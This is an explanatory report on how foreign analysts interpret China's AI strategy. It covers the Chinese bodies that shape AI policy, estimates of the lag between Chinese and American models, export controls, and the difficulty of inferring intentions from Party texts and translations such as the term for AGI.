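# How analysts interpret China's AI strategy and its willingness to accept risk

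## Who makes Chinese AI policy, and where China's AI stood in 2026

China is the world's second-largest developer of artificial intelligence (AI), after the United States. The Chinese Communist Party and the government it directs (together, the Party-state) have treated AI as a national priority since 2017, and Chinese companies now publish several of the most heavily used AI models. Foreign analysts claim that Beijing is following a long-term plan to dominate the technology, and that it accepts more risk than Western developers do when it uses AI systems or releases them to others.

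China's AI policy comes from the Party leadership, the cabinet, several ministries, hundreds of local governments and the army, which do not all want the same thing from it. People who debate China's AI strategy usually write of "Beijing" or "China" as though it were one actor with a single plan and appetite for risk.

### The bodies that matter

The Politburo, some two dozen senior Party leaders under General Secretary Xi Jinping, sets the direction of AI policy and leaves the details to others. Several times a year, its members hold a study session where an expert lectures and Xi gives a speech, and the state news agency Xinhua publishes a summary. Two of these sessions have dealt with AI. The leaders want faster development and less dependence on foreign technology, but they also want to control the risks. ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) found both aims in their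 public remarks.

The State Council, China's cabinet, issues the national AI plans in its own name, and its main interest is economic growth. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the planning agency under it, drafts the five-year plans and coordinates AI Plus, the programme for spreading AI through the economy, society and government. The NDRC treats AI much like railways or power lines, as infrastructure to site, finance and connect. In 2022 it and three other agencies launched "East Data, West Computing", which Yu (2026), in *China's Approach to AI*, describes as a way to move data centres to western provinces where land and electricity cost less.

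The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) oversees manufacturing, telecoms and electronics. It wants factories to adopt AI and Chinese suppliers to provide the chips, software and robots. The Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST) gives priority to research. It housed the office in charge of the 2017 national plan, but it lost several functions in a 2023 reorganisation that also put a new Party commission on science and technology above the ministries.

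Two other bodies approach AI as something to control. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates the internet and also serves as the office of a Party commission, is concerned first with the content that chatbots and recommendation systems show the public. The Ministry of State Security, the civilian intelligence service, worries about foreign powers and domestic enemies. Its minister, Chen Yixin, wrote in September 2026 that "hostile forces" could use AI against China's political and ideological security. ABC News reported that Chen named two American models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT, as examples of how AI makes it easier to find software flaws and turn them into weapons.

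Provinces and cities compete for AI companies and skilled people. They want jobs, tax revenue and a local success to show Beijing, and many back the same industries at the same time. The People's Liberation Army (PLA) is the Party's army and is outside the government structure. It answers to the Central Military Commission, which Xi chairs. It wants AI for weapons, command and planning, a programme it calls intelligentization.

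Companies build China's leading AI models. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts three American firms contending for the lead (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google) and dozens of competitive developers in China. DeepSeek began as a side project at a hedge fund, Z.ai (also called Zhipu) came out of Tsinghua University, and Moonshot AI is a Beijing start-up. The internet giants Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu also have their own models, and the food-delivery company Meituan began competing in June 2026. Yu quotes an official slogan that describes the intended division of labour: "The government builds the stage, enterprises put on the show."

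The state's policy of self-reliance sometimes conflicts with AI companies' wish to win this year's race. The state steers state-linked clouds and data centres away from the American chipmaker Nvidia and towards domestic chips, partly through what Yu calls informal guidance. Meanwhile, developers racing to train the next model have rented Nvidia processors abroad.

### The texts

Most of the argument about China's intentions turns on five documents and speeches.

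- July 2017: the State Council issues the *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan*, with goals for 2020, 2025 and 2030.
- 31 October 2018: Xi speaks on AI at a Politburo study session.
- 25 April 2025: Xi speaks at another Politburo study session on AI.
- August 2025: the State Council issues its opinions on AI Plus, which give guidance to ministries and local governments.
- March 2026: the National People's Congress, China's legislature, approves the 15th Five-Year Plan, covering 2026 to 2030.

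### AGI, open weights and compute

A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models at a given time. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches human performance across most intellectual tasks, and several American companies exist to build it. There is no agreed test for AGI. In *Are the US and China really in an AI 'race'?* (2026), a podcast from the Washington think tank Brookings, R. David Edelman of MIT said that one can argue some form of AGI already exists. Translation adds to the difficulty because the usual Chinese term, *tongyong rengong zhineng*, can also mean "general-purpose AI".

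A model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers it acquires in training, and they determine how it responds. The developer of a closed model keeps them private and sells access. The developer of an open-weight model publishes them, so that anyone can download, run and modify the model, and nobody can recall the copies afterwards. Edelman compared a closed model to a meal in a restaurant and an open one to getting the recipe. (The comparison flatters many open models, whose developers publish the weights and keep the training data to themselves.)

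Most Chinese developers publish their models' weights and charge far less than foreign competitors, according to *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission. By March 2026, other developers had built more than 100,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. On OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers choose among models, DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash handled about 85 trillion tokens (fragments of words) in the 30 days to 7 October, more than any other model, China Daily reported in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). Low prices explain much of this usage, so it is weak evidence of which models are best.

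Compute is the processing power, mostly from specialised chips, that developers need to train and run models. It is the resource China lacks most.

### How far behind

Most outside estimates from 2026 put the best Chinese models between four and nine months behind the best American ones. Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology at the Brookings Institution, gave a cautious estimate of "several months or more" when he testified to a committee of the US House of Representatives in April (*Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, 2026). The research group Epoch AI, which combines many benchmarks (standard tests) into one index, found that every model at the frontier since 2023 was American, and that Chinese models had trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. In November, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, the writer Dan Wang still put the American lead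 at six to nine months.

Estimates of how many months Chinese AI models lag behind American ones are less precise than they seem. To calculate the lag, an evaluator looks for the date on which an American model had reached the Chinese model's score, but usually no American model has exactly that score. The evaluator can count from the American model with the next higher score, which shortens the lag, or from the one with the next lower score, which lengthens it. The newsletter writer scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, prefers to fit trend lines through all the scores and measure the distance between them. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, reports that Britain's AI Security Institute tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro, released in April 2026, on a set of 70 tests of narrow hacking skills and placed it between an American model from August 2025 and one from November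 2025. The lag is about eight months if counted from the older model and about five if counted from the newer one.

The estimated lag also depends on the choice of tests. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested the same DeepSeek model on a broader suite and put it about eight months behind. On the narrow hacking tests, the British institute estimated that leading open models overall were four to seven months behind, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

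Chinese sources tend to give smaller gaps, often as percentages. China Daily, a state-run newspaper, cited Bloomberg Intelligence as putting the performance gap at about 3 percent after a DeepSeek release in September, down from 9 percent in May and 15 percent earlier in the year. It also cited Stanford University's AI Index for a gap of 2.7 percent in March. The two sets of figures must measure different things, because otherwise the gap would have more than tripled between March and May. The Stanford figure is based on Arena, a website where users vote for the better of two answers, and a model can please voters while falling short on long or difficult work. Zhang Yaqin, a dean at Tsinghua, told China Daily that the lag was two to three months, which is at the low end of published estimates.

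AI model rankings swing as new models are released. Moonshot's Kimi K3 ranked third in the world in July on the index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis, but had slipped to ninth by mid-September. Its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, ranked fourth on 26 October, three points behind the leading American model, according to the Korean press report *중국 AI, 미국 턱밑 추격…문샷AI·딥시크 'AA 평가' 최상위권* (박, 2026).

Kimi K3 did much worse on hard tasks with many steps. UK AISI / CAISI (2026), a joint test by the British and American institutes, had it attack a simulated company network in 32 steps. It reached step 17 on average, while the strongest American models averaged 28.5. The institutes also asked it to write working attacks on 41 known flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser. It never gained full control of the target, while the strongest American models did so about 20 times. But 박 reports that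 in October a DeepSeek model came second in the world on Artificial Analysis's hacking index. Three months of progress may explain some of the difference. The set-up of the July test may also explain some of it, because the institutes switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, and a tester using the public versions would meet refusals.

The Chinese experts interviewed by China Daily named similar weaknesses. Yu Xiaohui, former president of a state telecoms research academy, said Chinese models were broadly comparable in basic capabilities but weaker in demanding reasoning and tool use. Overall, the evidence supports a gap of roughly half a year, smaller on everyday questions and larger on long, difficult work.

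### Money, chips and export controls

The gap in spending is far wider. In April, Chan compared Alibaba's plan to invest over $53 billion in AI across three years with the $650 billion that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together planned to spend in 2026 alone. The average per company per year is about $18 billion against $160 billion, or one to nine. By June, the Carnegie Endowment (2026) put the American figure at some $670 billion, about 2 percent of US GDP.

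Private investment looks even more lopsided. *US vs China*, an unsigned web page that relays Stanford's AI Index, gives $285.9 billion for the United States in 2025, 23 times the Chinese figure. But private investment is a poor measure of a system in which the state supplies so much of the capital. Chan mentions a new $138 billion national venture fund, with robotics among its key targets, and provinces and cities also spend their own money.

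Wang puts US computing capacity at roughly seven times China's, and Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts it at nine times. The gap in new production is wider. David Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, cites an estimate that Huawei, China's leading maker of AI chips, will produce only 1 to 2 percent as much advanced AI computing capacity in 2026 as the United States. Feith favours strict export controls, and the low figure supports his position. Still, if the estimates are even roughly right, China must run much of its AI on foreign chips. That is consistent with a count cited by Chan, in which domestic chips made up nearly 41 percent of Chinese sales in 2025.

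US export controls are the main cause of the shortage. Companies need a licence to sell certain goods to China, and Washington can refuse it. The first Trump administration stopped the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC from making Huawei's chips and kept the most advanced chipmaking machines out of China. In October 2022 and in 2023, the Biden administration restricted sales of advanced AI chips and the tools for making them. The government later partly relaxed the rules by allowing sales of Nvidia's H200. In *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, Tang and Tran (2026) expected this decision to help Chinese firms train frontier models in the short term.

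Shortages make China's conduct harder to interpret. Chinese developers put unusual effort into cheap, efficient models, which an analyst may read as national strategy. Chan's testimony attributes this effort both to Beijing's priorities and to a lack of chips and capital, but gives more weight to the lack of resources when explaining the developers' own choices.

In late 2026 the shortage got worse. Since 19 November, a US rule has required licences for Chinese companies to access large amounts of advanced American computing power in overseas data centres, which had been a legal way around the ban on imports. American developers were also getting better at blocking distillation, which means training one model on the answers of a stronger one. Moonshot expects its usual six months between major releases to stretch to a year or more if it loses its overseas compute entirely, according to unnamed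 people cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). EconoTimes' *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten* (2026) reports that Tencent has announced a delay to its next model and that Alibaba expects slower cloud growth until 2028. Z.ai had planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, in November, but may now need until early 2027 or later. Meanwhile, it has released GLM-5.4, a 750-billion-parameter model that the company says performs as well as models with two to three trillion.

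## How analysts move from Chinese texts and conduct to claims about intentions

Nobody outside the Chinese leadership can observe what it intends to do with AI, so analysts infer its intentions from the texts officials publish and from what ministries, soldiers and companies do. Conduct can be ambiguous, as with China's cheap, efficient models, and texts are ambiguous in other ways.

An official statement is a text that a Party or state body issues, or that a leader delivers in office. Conduct is what people and organisations do, such as which rules a regulator enforces, what equipment an army buys and which models a company releases. An inference is a conclusion about intentions that an analyst draws from texts, conduct or silence, and that no official statement contains. For example, the State Council's 2017 plan states the goal of making China a world leader in AI by 2030. The claim that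 this goal is a step towards displacing the United States is an inference, however widely it is shared in Washington.

### Ranking the evidence

Some Chinese texts deserve much more weight than others. Howard Wang explains in *Political Discourse, Debate, and Decisionmaking in the Chinese Communist Party* (2025), a study for the American research organisation RAND, that Party leaders argue with each other in classified papers and in *neibu*, an internal system closed to the public. They publish once they have reached agreement, or at least the appearance of it. The weight of a public text therefore depends largely on how many leaders had to accept it.

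Analysts give priority to national laws, State Council documents and texts that the Party leadership approves collectively, such as five-year plans. The drafters of the report to the Party Congress, which meets every five years, receive several thousand suggested revisions over a year. Such documents are good evidence of what the leadership has agreed on and told officials to do, but poor evidence of its reasons, because people can agree to the same compromise for different reasons. The documents cannot show whether anyone obeyed. Unlike State Council opinions such as those on AI Plus, laws also bind companies and citizens.

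A speech by Xi shows what he wants officials to hear and often comes before a change of policy, but it sets no budget or deadline. Wang advises analysts to look in speeches for *tifa*, fixed phrases that officials repeat word for word to show their support. If officials avoid a leader's phrase or prefer a rival one, they may be resisting the policy behind it. Deng Xiaoping's formula that "peace and development" were the theme of the times dates from 1978, but leaders disputed it for years, and it entered a Party Congress report only in 1987.

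Comparing word counts within a single document is a much worse method. Many analysts noticed that "security" appeared 91 times in the 2022 Party Congress report, up from 54 in 2017, and some concluded that security now mattered more than policy areas with fewer mentions. Wang thinks they misunderstood how the Party writes. Study Times, a Party newspaper, had already warned in 2012 that readers who counted mentions would wrongly dismiss whatever the leaders had mentioned less.

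Articles signed by ministers and other officials rank lower. Wang calls such texts semi-authoritative, meaning that the author has influence but represents one of probably several views inside the Party. Security minister Chen Yixin's warning that "hostile forces" could exploit AI is good evidence of his ministry's view of the technology but weak evidence of what planners at the NDRC think. The outlet also matters, because an unsigned editorial in the People's Daily, the Party's main newspaper, has the Central Committee's approval and a signed column in a city newspaper does not.

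Provincial and city plans mostly show what local officials think will please Beijing or bring in investment. In December 2023 Inner Mongolia held a national-sounding contest for AGI applications in Ulanqab, a city with a large data-centre industry. *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy*, an article from the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research institute, includes the contest among its evidence that AGI has become national policy. But Ulanqab had its own reasons to host the contest, because it rents out computing power.

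Articles by professors and in military journals rank below these, and they show what ideas are in circulation. Leaders later adopt some of those ideas. Xi began calling for a "world-class military" in 2016, and Wang thinks the phrase very likely came from air force theorists who had written of a "world-class air force" a few years earlier. But a reader of Chinese military journals in 2014 could not have known which of many proposals Xi would adopt.

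Conduct does not fit neatly into the same ranking. Budgets and procurement notices show what an agency was willing to pay for, and where spending and speeches diverge, spending is usually the better guide to priorities. But a procurement notice is a request, so it cannot show whether the equipment arrived or works, or how commanders mean to use it. Secret purchases never appear, which is a serious gap in studies of military AI. Company behaviour shows what is profitable and what the state permits. Jamestown quotes Wu Yongming, Alibaba's chief executive, who called AGI a certainty, and treats his remark as a sign that the Party-state also thinks AGI is attainable. But Alibaba sells AI and cloud computing, so Wu would have had reason to say this whatever the Politburo thought.

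An omission from a text is the weakest evidence of intentions. *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* (2026), an article from the AI news site Transformer, points out that the AI Plus opinions don't mention AGI. The leadership might have left the term out because it has no interest in AGI, because it wanted to hide its interest, or because it thought a plan for spreading AI through factories and hospitals was the wrong place to discuss it. An omission is informative only when the drafters had a strong reason to include what they left out.

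### A professor's advice

In September 2025 a journal of Renmin University in Beijing published an essay by Di Dongsheng on how China could win the AI competition with the United States. *China's AI Strategy*, as the newsletter Sinification titled its translation, argues that the contest will depend on the more than six billion people who live in neither country, because whoever gathers their data and earns money from them will improve faster. Di says free Chinese models draw other countries in, and likens this to "encircling the cities from the countryside", Mao Zedong's civil-war strategy of building strength in the periphery before attacking the centre. He recommends subsidies, finance and diplomatic pressure to spread Chinese AI abroad, "even at a loss if necessary".

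A foreign reader could understandably take this essay for Beijing's plan. It has a Maoist slogan and a list of state instruments, and Di has frequent exchanges with officials at the NDRC, the foreign ministry and the MIIT. The essay also fits what Chinese AI companies do, since most of them publish their models' weights and charge little. Rebecca Arcesati, an analyst at the German institute MERICS, says in her introduction to the translation that the pursuit of foreign markets Di urges is already starting.

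But Di writes "we should", and an adviser who urges a government to use every available tool probably thinks it is not yet doing so. He is more careful when he describes the present, writing that, "if I understand correctly", China's open approach is "objectively" thwarting American hopes of a monopoly. This describes an effect and leaves open whether anybody planned it. A company short of money and customers might also give its model away to attract foreign developers.

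Elsewhere in the essay, Di predicts that the AI bubble will burst, advises investors to move into gold, silver and Chinese currency, and says that the Chinese have an innate ethnic talent for mathematics. Nobody cites these passages as State Council policy. The Mao passage comes from the same source, so an analyst who attributes it to Beijing but the investment tips to Di needs some other reason for treating them differently. The essay is good evidence that a well-connected scholar was recommending this strategy in 2025. Showing that the state had adopted it would require a State Council document or a budget line for selling AI abroad at a loss.

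### Eight characters from April 2025

The Politburo's study session of 25 April 2025 shows how an inference can start from a single phrase. Xi gave a speech at the session, and the official summary, *习近平在中共中央政治局第二十次集体学习时强调*, contains the phrase 占领先机、赢得优势 (word by word, "occupy", "early chance", "win", "advantage"). The phrase names a goal for China in AI, and the rest of the sentence makes breakthroughs in basic theory, methods and tools the condition for reaching it.

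State media published two English versions within days, one in China Daily's *Xi urges promoting healthy, orderly development of AI* (2025) on 27 April and another on the China Daily site on 29 April. Outsiders who made their own include CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, and two newsletters on Chinese policy, Sinocism and Geopolitechs, in *China Sets Ambitious Agenda for AI in High-Level CPC Politburo Study*.

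| Translator | English version |
|---|---|
| Geopolitechs | "seize opportunities and gain advantages" |
| China Daily, 29 April | "gain a head start and secure a competitive edge" |
| China Daily, 27 April | "gain a first-mover advantage and secure a competitive edge" |
| Sinocism | "seize the initiative and gain the advantage" |
| CSET | "seize this critical moment and win superiority" |
| Jamestown Foundation | "seize the decisive opportunity and win the advantage" |

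Jamestown concludes from this phrase that the speech was "a tacit endorsement of AGI as an attainable horizon". That inference takes several steps, and each adds something to the phrase.

DigiChina's *Forum*, a discussion hosted by Stanford University, notes that Xinhua's report is the most extensive public account of Xi's speech. The report is a summary, so translators cannot work from his full remarks, and outsiders cannot check what he stressed or what the agency left out.

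The word "decisive" in Jamestown's translation of Xi has no counterpart in the Chinese. The Party does have a word for it, *juedingxing*, and uses it with care. In 2013 the leadership changed its description of the market's role in allocating resources from "fundamental" to "decisive", and Wang recounts that Party media later credited Xi with the change. Some policymakers in Washington held that whoever built AGI first would gain and keep a "decisive strategic advantage", and a reader who knows that idea may read it into the translation. Elsewhere in the same article, Jamestown translates the same characters without "decisive", as "gaining the upper hand and securing an advantage".

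Still, the choice of translation makes only a limited difference. CSET's "win superiority" is about as strong, and even the official "first-mover advantage" is openly competitive. In all six versions, Xi wants China to be early and strong in AI but names no rival.

Jamestown also reports that Xi "urged" the Politburo to seize the opportunity, which turns a condition into a command. The summary emphasizes how much China still has to do. Just before the phrase, Xi admits to weaknesses in basic theory and key technologies and tells officials to face up to the gap. Just after it, he calls for a concentrated effort on high-end chips and basic software. The official headline adds that China should stress practical applications.

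Jamestown next connects the summary to AGI. The summary never mentions AGI, but it does refer to "new-generation AI", and Jamestown observes that the State Council's 2017 plan listed research on general AI under that heading. The point about vocabulary is fair, but a leader who uses an umbrella term has not endorsed everything it covers. (The 2017 wording may also refer to general-purpose AI.) Finally, Jamestown relies on timing. Xi spoke three months after DeepSeek released R1, a model that impressed foreign observers, so Jamestown reads his general encouragement as a judgement that AGI was within reach. By using the word "tacit", Jamestown concedes that he did not say so.

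The sentence in the speech is evidence that Xi had decided to pursue AGI only to the extent that a leader with that goal would be more likely to say it than one who wanted better chips and more AI in factories. Either leader would very probably call for an early lead and for breakthroughs in basic theory, so the sentence should hardly change anybody's mind. Xi may well want AGI, though, and Jamestown has other documents to argue from.

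### What larger bodies of text can show

Alastair Iain Johnston, a political scientist at Harvard, discussed problems of quotation and translation in "Shaky Foundations", a 2019 article in the journal *Survival* about the thinking behind the first Trump administration's China policy. One remedy for selective quotation is to read many more texts.

Kang, Wong and Chan (2025), in *What Does China Want?*, used official texts to infer the intentions behind China's overall foreign policy. Their sources were the People's Daily, the Party magazine *Qiushi* and leaders' speeches. They used computer-assisted analysis on 12,000 articles and hundreds of speeches by Xi to track the phrases "struggle", "rise of the East, decline of the West" and "no intention to replace the United States". They concluded that China is a status quo power, more concerned with the survival of its regime and with long-standing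 claims such as Taiwan than with global leadership.

Kang, Wong and Chan (2025) report more of their counts in a magazine article, *What China Doesn't Want*. They found that the phrase about the rising East, which has alarmed many in Washington, had appeared in only 32 People's Daily articles. Cooperation was the main theme of the 176 speeches between 2012 and 2024 in which Xi referred to the United States. They also read 290 speeches by Xi and two of his foreign ministers closely, and found no wish to be a hegemon that sets global rules alone.

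Counting a set phrase across a newspaper is sounder than counting a word within one report, because officials are supposed to repeat set phrases exactly. But it works less well for subjects that officials prefer not to name. In one of four critical letters published in the same journal a year later (Doshi, Ghiselli and colleagues 2026, *Correspondence*), Andrea Ghiselli and Todd Hall object that Beijing usually attacks the United States through euphemisms, which a search for the country's name will miss. If so, the 176 speeches are a biased sample, because Xi would name the United States only when he was being friendly, and cooperation would be the leading theme whatever he thought.

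Ghiselli and Hall also argue that even if China's goals have stayed the same, its "operational tempo and risk tolerance" have risen with its capabilities. They are referring to clashes with neighbouring countries, so an analyst would need separate evidence to make the same claim about AI. The distinction matters because even if texts prove that a government's goals are constant, analysts can't infer from them how much danger it will accept to reach those goals. Not all the letters were hostile. Gruffydd-Jones (2026), in *Correspondence*, called the article "a much-needed challenge" to the consensus. Kang, Wong and Chan published a reply.

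Another limit of counting words is that a word used mostly about domestic matters may still affect foreign policy. Brookings' *Douzheng*, named after the Chinese word for "struggle", finds Xi using the word about domestic matters: fighting corruption and crime, and advancing socialism. But Xi also told officials to "dare to struggle" before he told them to "be good at struggling", and Brookings argues that diplomats took this sequence as encouragement to be combative abroad.

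Analysts can reach opposite conclusions depending on which texts they choose. The Asan Forum's *The Persistent, Soaring Ambitions of Xi Jinping's "New Era"* relies on close reading of Party Congress reports and finds great ambitions for China's global position. In the 2017 report, for instance, Xi credits the Party with bringing the country to "a leading position" in economic and technological strength and in defence. Congress reports carry more authority than newspaper articles, so Kang and colleagues cannot dismiss this evidence just because it comes from fewer pages. But "a leading position" could also describe one of several leading countries.

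In an exchange about *What Does China Want?* in the newsletter Pekingnology, a reader agreed that analysts should not ignore peaceful statements, but pointed out that rising powers rarely announce a plan to dominate. Official discourse would therefore "look very similar" whether or not China had one. The same objection applies to Jamestown's argument, which reaches the opposite conclusion. Kang and colleagues emphasize that Xi did not call for global leadership in his 2021 speech for the Party's centenary. An ambitious leader might well have kept quiet too, so the omission is weak evidence of his intentions.

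Official texts can still be informative. In *Reading China*, Julian Chan and Weifeng Zhong (2018) trained software on the full text of the People's Daily from 1951 to early 2019, and used changes in the newspaper's priorities to build a leading indicator of changes in government policy. This is good evidence that the Party's public language is connected to its later actions. The evidence concerns shifts in policy priorities, which are easier to detect than final aims.

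### Reasons to distrust official texts

One reason to distrust published Chinese policy is that the real arguments take place in channels outsiders cannot read, so policy looks more consistent than it is. Wang warns that an uncritical reader of public documents may think the Party's objectives and resolve never change. The drafting process therefore biases analysts toward seeing a long-term plan. Foreign access has also shrunk under Xi, and a 2021 data security law sharply restricts what people in China may share abroad. Still, *Chinese Politics Since Hu Jintao* (2023) finds competing factions in official and semi-official publications, beneath a public show of unity.

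Chinese officials also write for foreigners, and may tell them what they want to hear. One check is to compare the Chinese text with the official English. The two agree well for the April 2025 phrase, and the English wording, "first-mover advantage", is unlikely to reassure foreign readers. Kang and colleagues add that the government also teaches Chinese schoolchildren that its aims are limited, which it would be unlikely to do if it had made up the claim for Washington. Pekingnology goes further and argues that repeating a message to 1.4 billion people constrains the government, because contradicting it would damage the government politically. This may overestimate the constraint, since the state controls the newspapers.

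The most serious charge is that China deliberately conceals its intentions. Deng advised China to "hide its capabilities and bide its time", and Jonathan Czin describes how the 2008 financial crisis set off a debate in Beijing about whether to keep following that advice. H. R. McMaster, who was Trump's national security adviser in 2017, still describes the Party's strategy as "cooption, coercion and concealment" in History We Don't Know's *What's Old and New*. Governments do hide things, and Deng's advice is real. But if an analyst treats every peaceful statement as deception and every hostile one as sincere, no statement could count against the theory.

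Concealment is more plausible for projects that involve few people. The Party governs through some 100 million members, who cannot carry out a policy they have not been told about. Wang makes this point about tifa, which are a code but not a secret one. AI Plus needs the cooperation of ministries, mayors and hospital managers, so a public text that badly misdescribed it would defeat its own purpose. A weapons programme or a single well-funded laboratory needs far fewer people. Official texts are therefore much less reliable about such projects, which could include a secret effort to build AGI.

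### Who gains from the race story

Some participants in disputes about what China wants also have a financial stake in the answer. Transformer traces how American technology companies have used the idea of an AI race since 2017. In 2018, when Mark Zuckerberg appeared before senators after a scandal over Facebook users' data, he warned of "a real strategic and competitive threat" from Chinese companies and argued that limits on technologies such as facial recognition would make America fall behind. Scale AI and Palantir urged the Pentagon to spend more on AI to counter China, and both won large defence contracts in the same period. In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website against SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety tests for powerful models. The site warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". When the Trump administration asked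 for comments on its AI plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and cited it in every proposal, including one for looser copyright rules on training data.

Companies argue for opposite policies from the same premise. Anthropic's chief executive has called for tighter chip export controls so that China does not build powerful AI first. Nvidia calls the controls misguided and says America wins by sharing its technology with the world. Tighter controls would also hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors, while looser ones would let Nvidia sell more chips.

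The article also discloses its author's interest. Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), a foundation concerned with global catastrophic risks, is Transformer's main funder and also funds the Tarbell Center, where the author is a resident journalist. According to the article, the foundation has close links with Anthropic and funded both CSET and RAND, which appear to have shaped the Biden administration's efforts to contain China. The foundation has therefore supported both institutions that helped build the case for containment and a publication that attacks the story behind it. CSET also produced the "win superiority" translation, and RAND published Wang's study, though Wang lists other donors for that work.

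A claimant's interest does not settle whether a claim is true, but it is a reason to check the claim against evidence the claimant does not control. Transformer accepts that some advocates of the race story are sincere and have legitimate concerns. In 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his organisation needed billions in public money to keep up. One official later concluded it was a sales pitch. Zuckerberg had just as much to gain when he called Chinese companies a competitive threat, and by 2026 those companies were about half a year behind the American frontier.

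## What Beijing is trying to win with AI

People who describe an AI race usually don't specify what the winner would get. An analyst who writes that Beijing wants to dominate AI may mean that it wants to have the best models and research, to stop depending on foreign suppliers, or to use AI more widely than anyone else. Some mean that it wants to build AGI before the United States and gain a lasting advantage over its rivals. A government can have one of these goals without the others. For example, China could make all its own chips and still have mediocre models, or it could put cheap, second-best models into every factory in the country.

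The goals also threaten other countries to different degrees. Two countries can both do without foreign suppliers and run their hospitals with AI, but only one can be first to AGI. The goals sometimes conflict. Kyle Chan writes in Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* that after Washington allowed sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China, Beijing limited imports to protect its domestic chip industry. The limits may help China become self-sufficient, but they make it harder for Chinese developers to train the best models now.

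### Four goals in the official texts

China's leaders have said openly that they want to lead in AI. The State Council's 2017 plan set out three steps: to keep up with "globally advanced levels" by 2020, to lead in some technologies and applications by 2025, and to reach "world-leading levels" by 2030. DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), the source of this wording, also has China becoming "the world's primary AI innovation center". The Chinese has no article, and *zhuyao* can mean "main" or "major", so "a major world centre of AI innovation" is also possible. The rest of the plan makes the stronger reading more likely. It opens with a call to build a "first-mover advantage", and its goals for 2030 include "occupying the commanding heights of AI technology". The drafters also admitted that China lacked "major original results" in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips.

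Xi put more weight on independence when he spoke to the Politburo in October 2018. In DigiChina's *Translation* (2018) of the Xinhua summary, he wanted China to be in the "front ranks" of AI theory, where other countries could also be, and to hold the "high ground" in core technologies. He told officials to keep those technologies "firmly grasped in our own hands". He also called faster AI development a way to "gain the initiative in global science and technology competition".

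US export controls have since made independence more urgent. Chan told Congress in April 2026 that the 15th Five-Year Plan calls for "extraordinary measures" to break through the controls, especially in semiconductors. But self-sufficiency is compatible with almost any larger aim, since a government would need its own chips whether it only feared sanctions or planned to overtake the United States.

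The goal that officials describe in most detail is spreading AI through the economy and society. In 2018 Xi named education, medicine, sport, housing, transport, care for old and disabled people, and domestic service as areas in which to use it. In its AI Plus opinions of August 2025, the State Council called for AI to "reshape human production and life patterns" and create an "intelligent economy" and an "intelligent society", in the Jamestown Foundation's translation. In *China's next five-year bet on AI*, written before the legislature adopted the new five-year plan, Arcesati named self-reliance and diffusion as the plan's themes and warned that an "all-in embrace" of AI did not guarantee success.

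Diffusion is a political goal as well as an economic one. VandeHei (2026), in *Inside China's mind on AI*, describes officials who want AI used widely at home, but in forms they can monitor and steer. The 2017 plan openly presents AI as a way for the authorities to "grasp group cognition and psychological changes in a timely manner" and so maintain social stability. For this purpose, the Party needs systems that work reliably across the whole country more than it needs the world's most capable model.

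The texts contain much less about AGI. The 15th Five-Year Plan has half a sentence on it, which *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*, a post on the forum LessWrong, translates as "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". The first half of the sentence encourages work on AI agents, robots and other technologies. The 2017 plan has one disputed phrase, and neither the AI Plus opinions nor the summary of Xi's 2018 speech uses the term. None of these texts contains the idea that China should reach AGI first, or that whoever does so would keep a lasting lead.

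The introduction to the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, describes an American "race to achieve global dominance" in AI. The Chinese texts are less blunt, but the Party accuses other countries of "hegemony" and would be unlikely to announce it as its own goal.

Analysts disagree even about whether the American plan is aimed at AGI. *China and the United States Are Racing Towards Different Ends in AI* (Kulacki, 2025) describes the plan as part of a "singular pursuit of AGI". But Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk and governance at Cambridge, and the independent researcher Kristy Loke write in The Wire China that the Trump administration has seemed more sceptical of AGI than its predecessor and more interested in keeping the world on American technology. Lu Chuanying, a Chinese scholar writing in China-US Focus, infers a strategy of leadership "in the AGI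 domain" from American policy documents going back to 2019, including an executive order whose title refers only to leadership in artificial intelligence. Jamestown draws similar inferences from Chinese documents.

### A term with two meanings

Analysts who disagree about whether Beijing wants AGI are partly disagreeing about the term *tongyong rengong zhineng* (通用人工智能), which can mean either AGI or general-purpose AI such as today's chatbots. *Rengong zhineng* means "artificial intelligence", and *tongyong* means "general" or "general-purpose". William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang, China specialists at Georgetown's CSET, begin their list of common misconceptions with the term in *Chinese Artificial General Intelligence*.

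In the 2017 plan, the phrase appears under "big data intelligence" in a list of eight areas of basic theory. Jamestown translates the item as "data-driven general artificial intelligence mathematical models and theory" and takes it as proof that the state was already aiming at AGI. DigiChina's translators, working in 2017, before the term AGI was widely used in Washington, wrote "data-driven common AI data models and theories". They use "common" again three items later for swarm computing methods, where it clearly doesn't refer to human-level machines. The surrounding items also fit DigiChina's reading better, since they cover understanding language and images and making decisions with incomplete information.

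Jamestown also relies on the plan's call for AI with "strong generalization capabilities". In machine learning, generalisation means that a model performs well on data it did not see in training, which developers want from narrow systems such as spam filters as much as from AGI.

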